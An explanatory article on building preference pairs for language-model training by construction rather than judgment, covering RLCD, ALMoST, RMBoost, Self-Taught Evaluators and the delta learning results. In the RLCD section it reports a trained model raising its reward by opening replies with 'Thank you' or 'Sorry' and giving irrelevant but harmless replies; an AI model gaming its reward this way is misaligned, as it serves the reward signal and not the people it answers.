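# Ranking a response as worse because of how it was produced

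## What does it mean to label a response worse by construction?

After a language model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing, its developers train it further to answer people usefully. Part of this training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate responses that the developers supply. Another part uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Neither response has to be good. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often only better than the rejected one.

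A response is labeled worse by construction when the label comes from how the response was produced. One response in a pair is produced by a method that should give a good answer and the other by a method that should give a poor one, and nobody compares the two. Usually, a person or a model reads both responses and picks one, which gives a judged label. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), most of the preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, an openly documented language model, rank a response from a 32-billion-parameter model above one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

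### How a model learns from a pair

Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, divide the training methods into those that use a separate reward model and those that do without. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for quality. Developers fit it by minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

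Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x, y)$ the reward model's score for response $y$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. If the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

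Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reinforcement-learning problem just described has a known best solution. They rearranged that solution to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and put the result into the pairwise loss:

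$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The positive number $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference. Each term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plays the part of a score: it is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. (The rearranged reward has one more term, which depends on the prompt alone and therefore cancels in the subtraction.)

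Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is small when the model's implicit scores already agree with the label and large when they disagree. This is sensible if the labels are right, but it also means that once a model has learned from other pairs what a good answer looks like, a wrongly labelled pair produces a larger update than a correctly labelled one.

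Neither loss has a term for where the label came from or for the quality gap (how much better the chosen response is). An expert's careful verdict and a guess based on a model's name therefore enter the formula in the same way.

### One prompt, two kinds of label

For a judged label, a model writes two answers to a question, such as how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and a labeller compares them. Lambert describes the usual scale, which runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the labeller must choose. Even when labellers record how strongly they prefer an answer, developers commonly reduce this to a chosen/rejected label before training the reward model.

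In one example of a constructed label, the chosen response is "Lower the egg into boiling water, take it out after six minutes and cool it under the tap." The developer can then make the worse response in four ways.

- A degraded prompt: the same model receives an added instruction to be unhelpful, and writes "It depends how you like your eggs."
- A weaker model: a much smaller model receives the original question, and writes "Boil the egg for ten to twelve minutes."
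- A deliberate error: somebody, or a program, changes "six minutes" to "sixteen minutes" and leaves the rest alone.
- A rewrite that breaks a written principle: the principle might be to treat the user with respect, and the rewritten answer "Six minutes. Most people know this by the age of ten."

A response's generator is the model that wrote it, together with its prompt and settings. One way to produce the response labeled worse is to use a second generator with a weaker model or a degraded prompt. The two generators write separately, so their responses may differ in every word. Another way is to insert an error into the good response or rewrite it, which can leave much of the text the same.

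A degraded prompt can simply leave out an instruction, without asking for a bad response. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the rule about the letter and once without it. The developer then adds both poems to the dataset under the full request and labels the one written without the rule as the rejected response.

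### Better on average, labelled one pair at a time

All four methods rest on the same step of reasoning. Write $\mu(x, y)$ for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues do in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). What the developer has grounds to believe is a statement about averages, taken over the prompts and over the responses that each generator might write:

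$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(x, y_c)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(x, y_r)\big]$$

By labeling the responses this way, the developer claims that the chosen response is better than the rejected one, $\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$, in every pair. The way the responses were produced does not guarantee this. For example, the size heuristic marks the response of the larger model in a family as chosen, but Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller model writes the better response on some prompts.

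Suppose, for illustration, that one generator answers 80 percent of questions correctly and another 60 percent, that only correctness matters, and that their mistakes are independent. The better generator is right and the worse one wrong in 32 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.4), the opposite happens in 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6), and both are right or both are wrong in the remaining 56 percent. If the worse generator's response is always labeled worse, the label is true in only about a third of pairs, even though 20 points is a clear difference between two models.

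Real mistakes are not independent, since both generators tend to get hard questions wrong, and this changes the shares. The share of true labels minus the share of backward ones still always equals the difference between the averages, here 20 points. But with the same averages of 80 and 60 percent, the backward share could be anything from zero to 20 percent, depending on which questions each generator gets wrong. The generators' benchmark scores are therefore not enough to determine how often the label is wrong.

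### Three ways for a pair to go wrong

A reversed pair is one whose rejected response is better than its chosen response. For example, if the prompt asks how long to soft-boil an egg, the larger model might answer "ten minutes" and the smaller one "six minutes". The size heuristic labels the larger model's answer as better, so training pushes the model towards it, even though ten minutes produces a hard-boiled egg.

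In a tie, the two responses are equally good, so either label is arbitrary. For example, both models may write "six minutes", or the inserted error may change six minutes to six and a half. If ties were labeled at random, their effects on training would roughly cancel. But labeling by construction marks the same generator's response as worse in every tie between the same two generators, so the effects add up. Since the responses do not differ in quality, the model can learn only whatever else distinguishes one generator from the other.

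Reversed pairs and ties make up a dataset's label noise. The remaining failure can occur without label noise. Suppose the chosen response gives the right cooking time in a numbered list, and the rejected response gives the wrong time in a paragraph. The label is correct, but the pair doesn't show whether the chosen response is better because of its cooking time or its format. If the same coincidence recurs across the dataset, the model may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label but is unrelated to quality.

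Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make this exact. They separate the features a model should learn to favour, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, from spurious ones it should ignore, such as length, formatting and markers of style. For a spurious feature $f$, which equals 1 if a response has it and 0 if not, they define

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

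The influence of a spurious feature can be measured by how accurately someone could guess the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when the two responses do not differ in it. In a sound dataset, that accuracy is 50 percent for every spurious feature. If only the chosen response has a numbered list in 70 percent of the pairs, only the rejected response has one in 10 percent, and the two match in the rest, the guess is right 80 percent of the time. The list would predict the label just as well if an expert had reread every pair and confirmed every label.

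### Why developers accept the risk

The obvious reason to label responses by construction is cost, though the saving depends on the alternative. Lambert puts spending on human preference data at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and cites a contract of about $500,000 as an example of a smaller one. Model judges are far cheaper. Geng and colleagues report spending about $10,000 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o score the responses for Tülu 3, an open training recipe that started from 271,000 prompts. That is under four cents a prompt, so the saving over a model judge is modest.

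Not depending on a judge probably matters more. Curci and colleagues list what can sway a model judge: length, formatting, and how closely the judge resembles the model that wrote the response. A judge also has to be good enough to tell the responses apart, which is a problem when no available model is clearly stronger than the one in training. A constructed label needs no such judge, but it is still subject to irrelevant influences, which now come from the tendencies of the two generators.

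The third reason is the wider quality gap. If one model answers the same prompt twice, the two answers are often about equally good, and a judge's choice between them is close to a guess. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) draws the two responses from contrasting prompts instead. It argues that deliberately making the responses differ loses the instructive close comparisons but makes the labels more accurate on average. This assumes the average gap is wide enough that few pairs are reversed or tied.

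### Two forerunners

The idea is older than chatbots. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, wanted a neural network to learn useful representations of words, and noted that labelling language data often takes skilled linguists while unlabelled text is free. So they took windows of text from the whole of English Wikipedia and made a corrupted copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. The network $f$ had to score the real window $s$ above the corrupted window $s^w$, where $w$ is the replacement word. The cost for each such pair was

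$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - f(s) + f(s^w)\big)$$

which is zero once the real window leads by at least one point. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives a common variant, $\log(1 + e^{-(f(s) - f(s^w))})$. This is algebraically the same as $-\log \sigma(f(s) - f(s^w))$, the loss that developers now use for reward models.

Even here the label holds only on average. In the window "the cat sat on the", replacing "sat" with "treaty" gives nonsense, but replacing it with "slept" gives good English. The sum in the paper runs over every word in the dictionary, including the original word, which ties with itself and so adds a constant that has no effect on training. Such a crude rule could still work because most words do not fit most gaps.

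*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy a few mediocre demonstrations. It then runs that policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, the policy takes a random action a quarter of the time. Any run with less noise ranks above any run with more, and runs at the same level count as equal. The Atari experiments used five levels with 20 runs each, which gives 4,000 ranked pairs without any human judgments of them. D-REX learns a reward function from these pairs, using a pairwise loss of the same form as the one above, and then uses that reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong.

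Brown and colleagues tested the assumption by plotting average performance across runs against noise, and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. They also argued that the order should usually hold between individual runs, because the number of bad actions in a long run is close to its average, so a noisier run almost certainly contains more of them. This argument simplifies a good deal by treating the states the policy visits as independent, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. The argument also carries over poorly to short written answers, because luck averages out over a thousand steps, but the answer about the egg depends on one number.

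Some wrong labels are tolerable in this setting. T-REX, the predecessor of D-REX, learned from rankings supplied to it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that T-REX still worked with up to around 15 percent of pairs wrongly ordered in a simulated hopping task. The experimenters made those errors by swapping neighbours in a sorted list, so most of them were probably between runs of similar quality, where a wrong label does the least harm.

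The D-REX experiments also include an early check for a shortcut. A noisier player tends to lose sooner, so the learned reward might have only rewarded survival. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained a second set of players with a reward of one point for every time step survived. D-REX did better than these players in every Atari game except, again, Pong.

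## Does a prompt that asks for a bad answer reliably produce one?

D-REX made a player worse by adding random actions. The simplest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that asks for a worse answer. This works on average, but the label on an individual pair is often wrong. For RLCD, the main early method of this kind, between 26 and 46 percent of the constructed labels did not match the preferences of a reward model trained on human preferences. Newer models follow such instructions better, but some refuse to answer badly or include a statement that the answer is bad.

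### How RLCD makes a pair

RLCD is short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. Yang and colleagues began with about 40,000 conversations per task, each ending where the assistant has to reply. The method has four steps:

1. Write a positive and a negative prompt by adding a few words in brackets to the last line. One ends with "Assistant (ethical and moral response):" and the other with "Assistant (unethical and immoral response):".
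2. Have the same language model continue both prompts.
3. Put both replies in the dataset under the original conversation, and mark the reply to the positive prompt as chosen.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs and use it for reinforcement learning.

The generator was a base LLaMA model with 7 or 30 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The harmlessness task used 16 pairs of descriptions, with one pair drawn at random for each conversation. The helpfulness task used one pair, and the story outline task used three. To increase the contrast, the harmlessness and helpfulness prompts also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so a prompt for a helpful reply marked the previous replies as unhelpful.

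The two prompts should describe very different levels of quality in wording that is as similar as possible. A negative prompt for "a short, unhelpful reply", for instance, would make it possible to tell the replies apart by length alone. Yang and colleagues think similar wording often deserves more attention than strong contrast, because RLCD is sensitive to very small hints. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, the trained model soon learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. When the descriptions covered only harmlessness, the model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since an irrelevant reply is seldom harmful.

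ALMoST, another method from 2023, gives the better generator more and better examples to imitate. Other methods prompt a model to follow or break a written principle.

A rejected response can be odd even when the label is correct. In one of the published pairs, the user wants to make an insulting claim about somebody. The chosen reply warns against it, while the rejected reply encourages the user, "even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim". Somebody trying to help with the insult would be unlikely to write that. The pair may teach a reward model to recognise a caricature of harmful advice, which is easier than recognising realistic harmful advice.

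### How often the labels were right

Yang and colleagues checked the labels against a separate reward model they had trained on human preferences. They also tested the reward models RLCD produced on 2,000 pairs with human labels. Both tests compared RLCD with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which the same LLaMA model writes two replies to an unaltered prompt and then judges which is better. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

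| Generator and task | RLCD labels that pass the check | RLAIF labels that pass | RLCD reward model agrees with humans | RLAIF reward model agrees with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmlessness | 54 | 44 | 52.4 | 35.6 |
| 7B, helpfulness | 68 | 56 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| 30B, harmlessness | 60 | 46 | 55.9 | 45.7 |
| 30B, helpfulness | 74 | 66 | 66.7 | 66.2 |

RLCD leads in every row, but on harmlessness at 7B it is barely better than chance. It leads there by almost 17 points mostly because RLAIF did so badly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because it reacts to the word "harmful". On helpfulness at 30B, the two reward models are practically equal.

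The checker also makes mistakes, and random ones pull the measured accuracy towards 50 percent. If the checker were right about 80 percent of pairs, and its mistakes were independent of RLCD's, the true accuracies would be about 57, 80, 67 and 90 percent, from the top row down. These are well above the measured accuracies, but the harmlessness labels would still be wrong in a third of pairs or more.

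The paper's appendix also has a theoretical argument for constructed labels. It assumes that the quality of a reply varies around an average set by the prompt, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge sees the quality of each reply with a random error of the same size. If both replies come from the same prompt, the judge picks the better one 75 percent of the time. If they come from contrasting prompts whose averages differ by $\delta$, it follows from these assumptions that the constructed label is right with probability

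$$P(\text{label is right}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of about 0.95 is enough to match the judge.

Yang and colleagues simulated pairs whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2, and found that the judge was right in 52.8 percent of them and the constructed label in 57.4 percent. However, they set the gap $\delta$ to 3, which would make about 98 percent of all constructed labels right. The accuracies in the table, between 54 and 74 percent, correspond to gaps of only 0.14 to 0.91, and in the same model the constructed label beats the judge on close pairs only once the gap exceeds about 1.1. So the argument shows what a very effective pair of prompts could do, and RLCD's prompts were much weaker. They did better than the judge in practice because the real judge was also far less accurate than the 75 percent it has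 in the theory.

### Judging the same pairs again

RLCD differs from RLAIF in how it produces both the replies and the labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs and had LLaMA relabel them using the RLAIF instructions. They trained one model on the constructed labels and another on the new ones, and GPT-4 compared the two models' outputs on 1,000 prompts per task. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, with the model trained on constructed labels first.

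| Task | Pairs written and judged by 7B | Pairs written and judged by 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0 to 14.0 | 54.6 to 45.4 |
| Helpfulness | 86.3 to 13.7 | 47.3 to 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 to 11.2 | 36.4 to 63.6 |

The 7B model could write a good reply and a bad one on request, but it could not tell them apart afterwards. The 30B model could do this well enough for the advantage to shrink on harmlessness and disappear on the other two tasks. (The model in training had 7 billion parameters in both columns.)

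I would not lean too heavily on the outlining result, because GPT-4 was the only judge.

 In the main experiment at 30B, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines to RLCD's by 64.1 to 35.9, while human raters slightly preferred RLCD's.

Still, judges have improved greatly since LLaMA-30B, and where a strong one is available, the prompt alone is probably no longer the most accurate source of the label. This suggests continuing to use contrasting prompts to write the replies, since the newly judged pairs came from them too, but adding a judge to check the labels. Relying on the prompt alone for the label makes most sense where judges are weak. Yang and colleagues mention long responses as a possible case, since a judge has to read both at once.

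### A good answer to a different question

Another approach produces a rejected response without asking for a bad answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used it to train a model judge without human labels. A language model, Mixtral, first answered a user's question normally. It then wrote a modified question, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the first, and a high-quality answer to the modified question. This second answer became the rejected response to the original question.

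They also tried asking directly for a bad answer. After one round of training on those answers, the judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses. The untrained model had scored 75.4, and one round with altered questions gave 83.8. A likely reason for the difference between the two methods is that a judge can spot a careless answer without thinking much about the question, but must read the question to see that a careful answer doesn't fit it. After five rounds with altered questions, the judge reached 88.3, slightly above the 87.0 from the same procedure with human-labelled pairs.

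The method can fail because an answer to the altered question may also answer the original. This happens in one of the paper's own examples, where the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000".

- The chosen response says that the percentage difference is about 35 percent.
- The rejected response says that the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200 is about 35 percent.

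The altered question was presumably about a percentage increase. Both responses divide 4,200 by 12,000 and show the same working, so the pair is a tie at best. It may be reversed, because "percentage difference" often means the difference divided by the average of the two numbers, which here is 14,100 and gives 29.8 percent. The rejected response correctly calls 35 percent the percentage increase.

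Wang and colleagues do filter their pairs. The current judge writes 15 separate judgments of each pair, and the pair stays if at least one of them agrees with the constructed label. The next judge then learns to imitate one agreeing judgment, including its reasoning. This test is lenient, because if each judgment agrees with the label with probability $q$, the pair survives with probability $1-(1-q)^{15}$. A tie on which the judge is evenly split will almost always survive. If the judge sides with the label only one time in ten, the pair still survives 79 percent of the time. In the percentage example, the judge gave both responses full marks for accuracy and preferred the first for using the "more specific" term. That reasoning went into the training data because it ended in the expected verdict.

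Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) used neighbouring questions earlier, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, for a test of model judges called LLMBar. They searched a dataset for the instruction most similar to the original, but set an upper limit on similarity because an instruction that is too close may have the same answer. A weaker model answered the original instruction. The rejected response was a stronger source's answer to the neighbouring instruction, so that it would look more polished.

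In one case the instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the neighbour was a question about how to calculate the surface area of any cube. The weaker model wrongly answered 144. The answer to the neighbour gave the formula $6s^2$, which leads to the correct area of 96. Under the constructed label, the wrong number ranked above the correct formula. Zeng and colleagues noticed this and changed 144 to 96 by hand.

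They had to check every pair, partly because of how they selected them. To make the test hard, they discarded candidates on which most of eight ChatGPT judgments agreed with the label, which made pairs with wrong labels especially likely to remain. Experts agreed with the final labels 94 percent of the time, but that was after people had corrected or removed the bad pairs, so the figure doesn't estimate how often neighbouring questions give a correct label without human checking.

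In LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers that looked right but were unhelpful. Most of the answers it wrote were instead either correct or obviously wrong. For example, when asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction.

### Asking for three out of ten

A request for a mediocre answer might avoid such caricatures. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for a response that merits 10 out of 10, and then for one that merits a lower score. They used the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. The model would have been a poor judge, since it gave about 80 percent of responses the same score, 4 out of 5.

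The stated score also sets the quality gap. The rejected score was 3 in the first round of training and 5 in the second, and the paper gives both 7 and 9 for the third. Raising the score improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The win rate rose from 23.4 to 25.9 percent over the three rounds, but ended at 23.7 percent when the rejected score was fixed at 3.

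Ratings from an independent reward model confirmed that average quality rises with the stated score, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many individual pairs were the wrong way round. They offer a proof that the chosen responses are better, but it assumes that the model's implicit scores cluster around the true quality, which is most of what needs to be shown. Their models had also already been trained on ordinary preference pairs, which gave them some information about what makes a response good.

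When given the prefix for a high score, the model sometimes opened with a phrase such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer". Xu and colleagues removed such responses with a text-matching rule, because a reader of a pair could have used the phrase to find the label without looking at the answer.

### Choosing the label before writing the second response

In RLCD the model writes the bad response without seeing the good one, so the bad response can turn out better by accident. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *RMBoost*. A model writes one response, and the method then picks a label for the second, either "more preferred" or "less preferred". The model receives the first response, the label and a list of criteria such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. If the label is "less preferred", the model chooses a few criteria and writes a response that is worse than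 the first on those.

The one relevant check suggests that this gives less accurate labels than RLCD, although it ought to give more accurate ones. Shen and colleagues had a model judge the finished pairs and removed those where its judgment contradicted the label. This removed about 25 percent of RMBoost's pairs and less than 5 percent of RLCD's. They think the difference arises because RLCD changes only one aspect at a time, although the RLCD prompt they print for question answering lists three. Another possible reason is that RMBoost's second response is a reworked version of the first, so the two are closer in quality and harder to judge. The paper's formal analysis does not settle which method labels pairs more accurately, because it assumes that the label chosen in advance is correct.

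Shen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L, a much stronger generator than LLaMA, and their negative prompts described in detail what makes an answer bad. More than 95 percent of their labels agreed with the judge, compared with 54 to 74 percent in the original check of RLCD. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks and judges were different and a model judge can miss the same flaws as the generator. Still, the difference suggests that better models and more explicit prompts make it more likely that a request for a bad answer will produce one.

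RMBoost's synthetic data is only slightly better than RLCD's for training reward models. Shen and colleagues trained four reward models for each of three tasks, using only synthetic pairs. RMBoost's pairs produced the more accurate reward model in seven of the 12 cases and RLCD's in four, with one tie. RMBoost also used about 30 percent more tokens.

### Whether newer models comply

Developers still write prompts of this kind. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, includes a prompt that tells a model to degrade a response in one new way at a time, for instance by adding wrong dates, contradicting itself or leaving the task unfinished. The prompt requires the drop in quality to be "SIGNIFICANT and HARD TO MISS", the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues asked of GPT-4. An obvious flaw makes the label more likely to be correct, but it also makes the pair easier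 to judge and the rejected response less like a model's natural mistakes.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected factual mistakes partly by instructing models to make subtle errors. Two model judges had to agree that a response was inaccurate before it counted as rejected. The checking was less thorough for Focus, another part of the benchmark, which used slightly rewritten prompts as LLMBar did. The researchers checked that method by hand, but did not check each of the 495 items.

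Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including this one, by finding items where stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. The most common cause of wrong labels was a response that satisfied the rule used to build or verify the item but wasn't the better answer. This category also includes inserted errors and automatic format checks, so it doesn't provide an error rate for prompts alone.

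The best recent evidence on whether models comply with such prompts concerns bad arguments. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four leading models to answer claims with a fallacy, such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject, and collected 23,990 responses. Two smaller models classified the responses. The figures are percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Refused | Complied and named the fallacy | Complied with no label or disclaimer |
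|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 19.3 | 79.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 68.9 |

Manipulative rhetoric is a sensitive request, and the same models might be quite willing to give a vague answer about boiling an egg. Kanke also did not have humans check the classifications. Even so, a developer who used Claude or GPT-5.5 to generate such pairs would run into trouble about half the time. A refusal is a different kind of bad answer from the intended fallacy. The problem is worse in a harmlessness dataset. If the user asks for something dangerous and the negative prompt calls for a harmful reply, a refusal is a good reply. The constructed label still marks it as rejected, so training pushes the model away from refusing.

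The wording of the request makes a large difference. When Kanke presented the task as producing examples for debate students, no model refused more than 0.6 percent of the time, but between 89 and 99 percent of the responses named the fallacy they contained, so a reward model could learn to look for the name. When the request asked for a deflection without naming any fallacy, GPT-5.5's share of unflagged responses rose from 9.1 to 48.9 percent, but Claude's refusal rate rose from 43.8 to 69.8 percent.

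## Is the smaller model's answer really the worse one?

A small model usually writes worse answers than a large one, so the size heuristic labels the smaller model's answer as the worse of the two. This avoids the refusals and disclaimers that a developer can get by asking a model for a bad answer. In the best-studied case, GPT-4o agreed with about four in five of the resulting labels. On some kinds of prompt, though, the smaller model does better on average, and there the heuristic gets more labels wrong than right.

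### ALMoST and its filters

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked responses by rules of thumb. A larger model should beat a smaller one, a prompt with more examples should beat one with fewer, and good examples should beat ordinary ones. They called the model they trained this way ALMoST. Their generators were base LLaMA models, as in RLCD, so every prompt included sample conversations to show how an assistant replies. For each of about 10,000 questions they collected five responses, in this order of supposed quality:

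1. 30 billion parameters, with three examples that the researchers had rewritten to be longer and more faithful to the question
2. 30 billion parameters, with five standard examples
3. 13 billion parameters, with three standard examples
4. 7 billion parameters, with three standard examples
5. 7 billion parameters, with one standard example

Each response counts as better than all those below it, so one question can give ten pairs.

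Kim and colleagues write that these assumptions are "often wrong", because random sampling sometimes makes a model of any size produce a poor response. They also had GPT-4 compare several generators with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on 80 questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, making 160 comparisons per generator.

| Generator | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
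| 7B, one standard example | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| 7B, three standard examples | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 13B, three standard examples | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 30B, five standard examples | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 7B, three rewritten examples | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 30B, three rewritten examples | 77 | 13 | 70 |

The examples mattered more than model size. A 7B model with the rewritten examples won 52 comparisons, while a 30B model with the standard ones won 39, so a developer who ranked the 30B model's responses higher because of its size would probably have gotten most of the labels wrong. ALMoST didn't include that pairing, but it did pair the two 7B generators that used standard examples. Each won 12 comparisons, so the labels between them were probably little better than chance.

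Kim and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs twice. A heuristic filter removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know". It also removed a pair if the chosen response was shorter than both the rejected one and $M - S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five responses' lengths. For instance, this length rule discarded a pair in which the 13B model answered a prompt about the moon with "What would you like to know?" and the 7B model gave some facts.

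The filter can't detect a confident mistake. Asked which language is most widely spoken in South America, the 30B model with standard examples said it didn't know, and the filter removed its response. The top-ranked response said Spanish, but it added 410 million speakers to 17.7 million and got 537 million. The filter doesn't stop that response from ranking above the 7B model's answer, which was just "Spanish."

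For the other filter, the researchers trained a reward model on 20,000 pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and kept a constructed pair only if the model agreed with its label. The method therefore relies on judged labels again. After both filters, 13,687 pairs remained out of a possible 100,000 or so.

The reward model trained on those pairs agreed with human labels on 65.2 percent of a set of helpfulness comparisons. Agreement fell to 63.3 percent without the StackExchange check, and to 55.5 percent when the heuristic filter was removed too, which is worse than the 59.4 percent from always picking the longer response. A reward model trained only on StackExchange pairs reached 63.7 percent. Most of ALMoST's success in this test therefore seems to come from the filters, and the ranking by size and examples seems to have added little that the StackExchange data didn't already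 provide.

### Learning from two weak answers

Later small models could follow instructions without examples, which removed much of the random failure seen in ALMoST. Geng and colleagues used such models to study whether the chosen response has to be good at all.

The researchers began with a case in which nobody could dispute the label. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, then generated responses with set numbers of headings and used a program to check the counts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when asked to include bold sections. They then trained it in several ways on 16,384 examples.

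| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections made it write fewer sections, since it already wrote almost six. When it was trained to prefer three sections to two, it wrote 81. So a model can learn how to improve from two responses that are both below its own level, which Geng and colleagues call the delta learning hypothesis. The model can also overshoot, because the pairs contained no information about where to stop. In the published example, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold.

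A second experiment looked at ordinary response quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to the smaller model's, so the chosen responses were never better than what it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas supervised fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7.

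A gain of 0.4 points is small, and the score on one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, fell by 1.3. The reversed control makes the result more convincing. When the researchers swapped the labels and trained the model to prefer the smaller model's responses, the average fell to 63.2. Both runs used the same texts, so the 1.1-point difference comes from the labels.

### Three billion parameters over one and a half

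Geng and colleagues ran a full-scale test using the Tülu 3 recipe, in which GPT-4o scores responses from many strong models. They replaced both the judge and the strong models with two small models. For 264,806 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Generating the chosen responses took about 6 percent of the original computation. They then trained the same 8B starting model that the Tülu developers had used and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

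| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The difference between 63.4 and 63.0 is best read as a draw. The size-labelled data did better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on following precise instructions, and the higher score is the best of five random seeds, although the Tülu developers also picked their best run. A draw is still remarkable because Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to improve.

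GPT-4o then relabelled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs and agreed with the size heuristic on 80.5 percent of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9. The two kinds of label were therefore about equally useful here, but the agreement doesn't show that 80.5 percent of the constructed labels were right, because GPT-4o has its own biases. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4o favoured long responses.

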